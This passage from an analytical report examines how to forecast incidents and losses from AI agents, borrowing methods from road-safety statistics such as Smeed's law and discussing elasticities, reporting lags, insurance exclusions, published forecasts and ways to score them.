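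Bad weather or a recession can affect many drivers at once, but neither makes them all crash at the same time. Last year's road deaths are therefore a good guide to next year's unless driving or safety changes. Smeed's law also predicts deaths, and each death counts as one, so differences in severity don't affect the total. AI losses in dollars vary in size, so a forecaster could predict the number of incidents exactly and still be wrong about the total loss by a factor of ten.

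### What could limit the largest losses

Severe losses may remain too rare to outweigh many small ones. If an outage costing $5.4 billion had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, its expected cost would be $54 million a year, the same as 270,000 mistaken purchases of $200. At one such purchase per 10,000 tasks, agents would lose that much if they ran 2.7 billion tasks a year. If they ran more, the small losses would cost more on average than the outage, unless the outage also became larger or more likely as use grew.

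The history of cyberattacks is somewhat reassuring. According to Henderson and colleagues, 82 per cent of the losses in Johansmeyer's 30-year dataset date from 1998 to 2004, although the world now depends far more on computers. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* describes newer catastrophes as smaller but apparently more frequent. War on the Rocks gives a combined loss of $8–10 billion for CrowdStrike and three recent attacks. That may be too high, because the four together cost at most $6.8 billion if none exceeded the newer figure of $1.7 billion.

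People also react to a disaster while it is happening. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, uninfected companies switched off their computers to keep the malware out. Henderson and colleagues suggest that their power law could overstate the worst cases because of such reactions.

Developers can limit a fault's reach by releasing an update in stages. Suppose a developer gives each update to 1 per cent of users first, and this trial catches 90 per cent of serious faults. The expected harm from a faulty update falls to about 11 per cent of what it would be without the trial (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%). The benefit is much smaller for faults that take months to appear.

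Restricting access to a model can reduce the risk from its dangerous abilities. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems. This gives them time only until another developer releases a similar model without the same limits.

Insurers are limiting their own losses, but this does not necessarily reduce the harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that they manage the risk of shared failures by excluding large outages at model developers and capping cover at tens of millions of dollars. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that if every customer can claim at once, customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading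 through general and professional liability policies. A company without cover may be more careful with its agents, but it bears the loss itself if something goes wrong.

Exclusions and caps also hide the losses a forecaster most needs to see. Parametrix expected insurance to cover at most 10 to 20 per cent of the CrowdStrike losses it estimated. If an agent causes a $500 million loss, the claims data will show only $20 million if the policy caps the payout there, and may show nothing if the policy excludes AI.

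## How can road data inform a forecast for AI agents?

Road data can help a forecaster choose the shape of a forecast for AI agents, but not the numbers in it. The rule for when a total peaks applies to any kind of harm. Smeed's exponent of one third doesn't apply to AI agents, because it describes how deaths rise when vehicles multiply and the population stays fixed. The few elasticities available for AI imply that ten times as much use would bring 1.7 to 8.5 times as many incidents, though the increase could be larger.

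### Which road patterns carry over?

Deaths per vehicle fell over decades as countries acquired more cars. In that time, people moved from walking to driving, road users may have learned more caution, and governments built motorways and hospitals. Car trips themselves changed little. These conditions only partly hold for agents. Developers can repair every copy of an agent at once, but people keep giving agents longer tasks and wider permissions. Waymo's injury crashes have grown roughly in proportion to miles driven, even though a driverless car's task hardly changes. A falling incident rate is a reasonable guess for agents, but a forecast should allow for a flat or rising one.

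The one-third exponent has a much narrower basis. It came from comparing countries in a single year, and even for roads, Andreassen found elasticities ranging from one third to one across three similarly motorized countries. There is no reason to expect the same exponent for software.

The peak in total road deaths is the pattern that applies best to AI agents, because any total falls once the rate falls faster than use grows. On roads this was fairly easy, since traffic in rich countries grew by only about 3 per cent a year after 1970. Use of agents is growing far faster. *Agent Adoption* (2025), by the market research company IDC, projects over a billion active agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. That is about 2.5 times as many each year, so incidents per agent would have to fall by 60 per cent a year to keep the total steady. In the index of AI incidents and use, the rate fell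 by about 56 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025. If incidents per agent fell at that pace, the total would still grow by about 11 per cent a year.

Road safety in poorer countries partly followed the pattern in richer ones. European latecomers to cars became safer faster, perhaps because they could copy proven measures, but in the 1970s most developing countries did worse than Smeed's formula predicted. Small firms are the latecomers to agents. A firm that starts in 2027 will get that year's models, including fixes prompted by other firms' mistakes, but it won't automatically get careful permission settings or people with time to check the work. Its model may therefore be safer than the ones early adopters started with, but its supervision may be worse. Koornstra's forecasts improved after he added a yearly safety gain that didn't depend on income, and a forecast for late adopters of agents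 probably needs a similar adjustment.

Policy may have brought the road peak forward in some countries because governments could reach carmakers, road builders and licensed drivers. Abraham and colleagues looked for a similar effect on deepfakes. Their adjusted measure of incidents dropped sharply after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020. It didn't improve after broader measures such as the EU's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety. They conclude that policy works when it reaches a platform that can enforce it. The evidence is thin, because the database held very few deepfake incidents before 2023, but the explanation is plausible. Among AI agents, only those that run on a company's servers clearly have such a platform.

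Agents are also easier to give up than cars. A family that depends on a car is unlikely to sell it just because national road deaths have risen. But Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, predicted in May that 40 per cent of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of weaknesses they discovered only after incidents. If many firms withdraw their agents, total incidents could peak without any task becoming safer.

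### The missing population

In Smeed's formula, deaths depend more on population than on vehicles. To use the formula for agents, we'd have to decide who the population is:

**incidents = k × agents^(1/3) × people at risk^(2/3)**

Suppose the number of agents grows 40-fold, as IDC projects. The result depends almost entirely on what happens to the number of people at risk:

| Growth in people at risk | Growth in incidents | Incidents per agent |
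| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.4-fold | −91% |
| 4-fold | 8.6-fold | −78% |
| 40-fold | 40-fold | No change |

More generally, if the number of people at risk grows in proportion to the number of agents raised to the power s, the overall elasticity is 1/3 + (2/3) × s. The elasticity rises from 1/3 when s is 0 to 1 when s is 1.

Treating the population as fixed made sense for roads because someone who never owned a car could still be run over, so most of a country was already at risk when cars were rare. An agent that shops or edits files mainly endangers its user or the user's employer, so the number of people at risk grows as agents spread, which pushes the elasticity towards one. Later, when most people already use agents and new agents serve the same people, s could fall close to zero. If Smeed's formula applied at all, its low elasticity would describe that later stage better than the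 present.

Even then, the comparison would be loose, because a person can die on the road only once but can lose money to agents repeatedly. Some agents may also deal mainly with other agents. PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026), an investment research report, describes a market in which agents trade with little or no human involvement, and reports that token volumes are growing far beyond what human use can explain. A mistake in such a market might harm a company account that no particular person was watching, so the world's population would not be a sensible value for P.

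The practical solution is to leave out the population term and project how many tasks a defined group, such as American customers who let agents shop for them, will delegate. New users then count as part of the growth in use.

### Published forecasts

Most forecasts of AI incidents predict something other than harm per agent task. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note that forecasting is an established practice in aviation, epidemiology and shipping, and they leave open the question of which methods from those fields would work for AI.

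The most detailed statistical forecast comes from researchers whose project began at a hackathon. They expect the AI Incident Database to record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. They fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, to the database's yearly totals. The model allows the growth rate to change in 2021 and gives recent years more weight, and the researchers adjusted its output to prevent dips. Their median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, or about 45 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range of about 1,250 to 2,500 for 2030.

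When trained on earlier years and tested on the next one, the model predicted 91 incidents for 2022, 120 for 2023 and 204 for 2024. The data showed 98, 149 and 215. The model's average error was 16 incidents, compared with 26 for a simple rule based on recent averages and growth. However, the simple rule was closer in two of the three years, and the model's predictions were too low every time.

The headline multiple is less reliable than the model. The researchers divided the range for 2030 by 215, the 2024 total in their table. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, gives 362 incidents for 2025. The same range is about 3.5 to 7 times that figure.

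The range is probably too narrow as well. The researchers tuned its width until it covered all three test years, so its coverage of those years isn't evidence that the width is right. A forecast five years ahead should also be less certain than one for next year, but the range for 2030 is only about two thirds of the median, while the one-year-ahead ranges in the tests averaged about 1.7 times the total.

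The forecast also covers all AI, not just agents, and doesn't measure how much AI is used, so it can't show whether AI will become more or less dangerous per task. The researchers acknowledge that they predict recorded incidents, ignore future policies and assume growth will continue indefinitely, although it would probably level off once everyone had adopted AI. They also note that one person compiled half of the database's reports.

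In April, Gartner (2026) published a forecast that comes closer to a rate. Gartner predicts that 15 per cent of companies' generative AI applications will have at least one major security incident a year by 2029, up from 3 per cent in 2025. It also expects the share with five or more minor incidents a year to rise from 9 to 25 per cent by 2028. Gartner attributes the increases to new ways of connecting agents to data and tools, but the announcement doesn't explain how it arrived at the numbers.

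If major incidents strike applications independently and at the same average rate, the rise from 3 to 15 per cent means about 5.3 times as many per application. But if each application also handled ten times as many tasks in 2029, there would be 47 per cent fewer major incidents per task. The forecast doesn't include task counts, so it is compatible with agents becoming either safer or more dangerous per task.

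Gartner (2026) also predicted that "death by AI" legal claims would exceed 2,000 worldwide by the end of 2026. The deadline is weeks away, but the count could depend heavily on which claims qualify.

Expert surveys are better suited to disasters too rare for a trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of such an event by 2050. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong forecasting record, gave 70 per cent, and members of the public gave 35 per cent. Experts and superforecasters both thought that the event, if it happened at all, was as likely to happen by 2035 as later. These are considered opinions, and their accuracy can't be judged for many years.

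Abraham and colleagues forecast the phase of driverless-car incidents instead of their number. They classed incidents in February 2025 as expanding rapidly and projected a return to a lower, controlled level. They used an ARIMA(0,1,1) model, which in its basic form forecasts a flat line at a smoothed average of recent values. This model would predict a fall after almost any sudden spike, so the forecast provides little information about road safety.

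### Building a forecast

A forecaster can do better by estimating use, elasticity, reporting and severity separately. The numbers below are invented, except for the elasticities.

A forecast first needs a definition of an incident and a unit of use. Mengesha and colleagues recommend a question with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. For example, of the purchases that American customers delegate to agents in a calendar year, how many does the customer not authorise? The question also needs a rule for counting repeats. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Here the unit is a purchase, so a fault that causes 1,000 unauthorised purchases counts as 1,000 incidents.

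The next step is to project use in the same unit used to estimate the elasticity, unless there is a good reason to apply the elasticity to a different one. IDC predicts that by 2027 the world's 2,000 largest companies will use ten times as many agents, while the load of tokens and software calls will rise a thousandfold. At an elasticity of 0.45, the tenfold rise in agents gives 2.8 times as many incidents, and the thousandfold rise in load gives 22 times as many.

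Projections of use can also be badly wrong. IDC expects agents to consume 3.7 trillion tokens or calls a day in 2029. PitchBook reports that Google alone processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens in one month, roughly 100 trillion a day. Google's figure covers all its AI, not just agents, but the gap is wide enough to make IDC's estimate look doubtful.

Suppose customers delegate 50 million purchases this year, one in 10,000 is unauthorised, and the number of purchases then grows tenfold. Using the elasticities from AI data for 2023 to 2025, and adding one above 1, we get:

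| Elasticity | Growth in incidents | Incidents a year | Incidents per 10,000 purchases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | – | 5,000 | 1.00 |
| 0.24 (database incidents and business spending) | 1.7-fold | 8,700 | 0.17 |
| 0.45 (incident and use indexes) | 2.8-fold | 14,100 | 0.28 |
| 0.93 (OpenAI's disclosures and ChatGPT messages) | 8.5-fold | 42,600 | 0.85 |
| 1.2 (hypothetical) | 15.8-fold | 79,200 | 1.58 |

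None of the three measured elasticities describes purchases or agents specifically, so the range is only a starting point. The table includes a hypothetical value of 1.2 because some risks, such as criminal attacks, could grow faster than use.

The choice of elasticity matters more here than the projection of use. If purchases grow between fivefold and twentyfold and the elasticity is 0.45, incidents grow between 2.1-fold and 3.9-fold. If use grows exactly tenfold, the three measured elasticities imply that incidents grow between 1.7-fold and 8.5-fold. A forecaster with limited time should therefore use it to get better incident data.

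Past data may not be enough to forecast incident rates, because agents change so quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers' usual models will always lag behind, and suggests using tests of current agents in place of a long claims history. A forecaster could run the same shopping tests on each new model and adjust the assumed incident rate based on the results. Tests miss some of what happens in real use, but their results are available before the next year's losses.

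The elasticities in the table come from recorded incidents, so the forecast must also account for changes in the reporting rate. If use grows tenfold and recorded incidents rise 2.8-fold, true incidents rise 5.6-fold when the reporting rate halves but only 1.4-fold when it doubles.

Even the current number of incidents has to be estimated, because some reports arrive late. McGregor (2026), who heads the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, calls this possible but "super hard" in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. The delay depends on the type of incident. Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day for deepfakes after 2021, but an average of 170 days for driverless cars. Company logs are faster but also incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38 per cent of incidents.

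The last step is to estimate severity. At $200 per unauthorised purchase, the 14,100 incidents in the middle case cost $2.8 million a year, up from $1 million. If the average loss doubles, they cost $5.6 million. Rare large losses need a separate line in the forecast because they don't happen in most years. A shared fault with a 1 per cent yearly chance of costing customers $500 million adds $5 million to the expected yearly loss, almost twice the $2.8 million from ordinary mistakes in the middle case.

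The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Their median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Reported losses had doubled in the three years to 2025, and another six years at that pace would take them to about $87 billion, so the median expert expects growth to slow even in the rapid scenario. These totals already combine the number of crimes with their size, so using their growth as the severity factor and multiplying it by growth in incidents would count the growth in incidents twice.

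### Why a constant elasticity never gives a peak

None of the forecasts in the table can produce a peak while use is growing. If incidents = k × use^b, then:

**growth rate of incidents = b × growth rate of use**

Both growth rates here are continuous. If b is positive and use is growing, the right-hand side is positive, so incidents must grow too. At b = 0.24, each further tenfold rise in use multiplies incidents by 1.7.

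Smeed's formula failed after 1970 for the same reason. To allow for a peak, a forecaster can add a yearly safety gain, r, that doesn't depend on use:

**incidents = k × use^b × e^(−rt)**

**growth rate of incidents = b × growth rate of use − r**

Total incidents now peak when the growth rate of use drops to r/b. Suppose b is 0.8 and better models cut incidents by 20 per cent a year at any given level of use. Incidents then rise as long as use grows by more than about 32 per cent a year, and fall when growth is slower. The date of the peak depends on how soon growth slows, which is as hard to predict for agents as it was for traffic.

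### How to check a forecast

A forecast is easier to score if everyone agrees in advance on the source, the dates and the rules. Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) is a good model. The drug company Roche asked how many healthcare incidents and hazards the OECD's monitor would show for February to May 2026. The question specified the web page, the filter and when the organisers would read the total. It also gave the totals for the same months in 2024 (59) and 2025 (103). At one stage, forecasters collectively gave a 72.5 per cent chance to a total between 105 and 134, which implies much slower growth than the previous year's 75 per cent.

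A year's incident total can grow after the year ends because editors add old incidents to the database later. The hackathon group's data had 215 incidents for 2024, while the AI Index has 233. A forecaster who bases a prediction on one snapshot and checks it against another could mistake late additions for a forecasting error. Saving a copy of the database when making the forecast avoids most of this confusion.

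Any model should also have to beat a rule that needs no model. The simplest assumes that next year's total will be the same as this year's. For something that is growing, a fairer rival assumes that the growth rate won't change. Here is how both would have done for 2025, using the AI Index totals of 149 for 2023 and 233 for 2024:

| Method | Forecast for 2025 | Error against 362 |
| --- | --- | --- |
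| Same total as 2024 | 233 | −36% |
| Same growth as the year before | 364 | +1% |
| The hackathon group's model | 302 | −17% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the group because its older data had fewer incidents for 2024. On that data, the growth rule would have given 310, close to the model's 302. For 2024, the growth rule would have missed by 12 incidents, and the model missed by 11. So far, the model hasn't clearly improved on the growth rule, which can be calculated by hand.

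Forecasters can test a model without waiting for new data by holding back recent data and predicting it from earlier data. Brüde and Elvik did this for road deaths, using only the years before each peak. The record for agents is too short to hold back whole years, but a company could fit a model to its logs from January to September and predict October to December. The company shouldn't adjust the model after looking at those last three months, because they would no longer be a fair test.

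Scoring use and elasticity separately also helps, because errors in the two can cancel out. A forecaster who expects purchases to grow tenfold, with an elasticity of 0.45, predicts 2.8 times as many incidents. If purchases grow only fivefold, the same elasticity implies 2.1 times as many. If incidents still rise to 2.8 times their original number, the forecaster predicted the total correctly but underestimated the elasticity, and will probably be wrong the next time.

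Small counts make such a test useless. Suppose a database has five relevant incidents this year. If use then rises tenfold, elasticities of 0.24 and 0.45 predict about 9 and 14 incidents, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 50 incidents at the start, the predictions are about 87 and 141, and the data would usually show which was closer.

### Separating scale from time

Comparing firms over time could show whether incidents per task fall because use grows or because models improve, as long as the firms' use grows at different speeds. A suitable model is:

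**incidents = firm factor × month factor × use^b**

The firm factor covers lasting differences, such as how cautious a firm is or what work it delegates. The month factor covers whatever affects every firm at once, such as a new model. What remains is the effect of scale, b. Suppose two firms use the same agent and give it the same kinds of task:

| | Tasks, year 1 | Tasks, year 2 | Incidents, year 1 | Incidents, year 2 |
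| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm A | 1 million | 2 million | 100 | 80 |
| Firm B | 1 million | 8 million | 100 | 160 |
| Both | 2 million | 10 million | 200 | 240 |

In the second year, Firm B has four times as many tasks as Firm A and twice as many incidents. Since 4^0.5 = 2, b is 0.5. Doubling its tasks should have raised Firm A's incidents from 100 to 141. Firm A had only 80, so improvement over time must have cut incidents by 43 per cent. Someone who saw only the combined totals would calculate an elasticity of 0.11 and attribute far too much of the fall in incidents per task to scale.

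Among real firms, incident rates may affect growth as well as the reverse. If firms with many incidents withdraw their agents, as Gartner expects, the firms whose use grows fastest will tend to be those that had few problems, and the estimated b will be too low. A developer could avoid this bias by giving customers access to a new feature in random order, then comparing those who received it early with those still waiting.

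Countries could serve the same purpose when they get an agent at different times, as happened when Meta launched Muse in some countries before others. But differences in press coverage could be mistaken for differences in safety, so the comparison would need to use the company's own records or insurance claims.

Insurers may be the most likely source of such data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that they pool policyholders' incidents in a shared database and work with model developers to track how much each policyholder uses AI. Together, those records would show each firm's incidents alongside its AI use.
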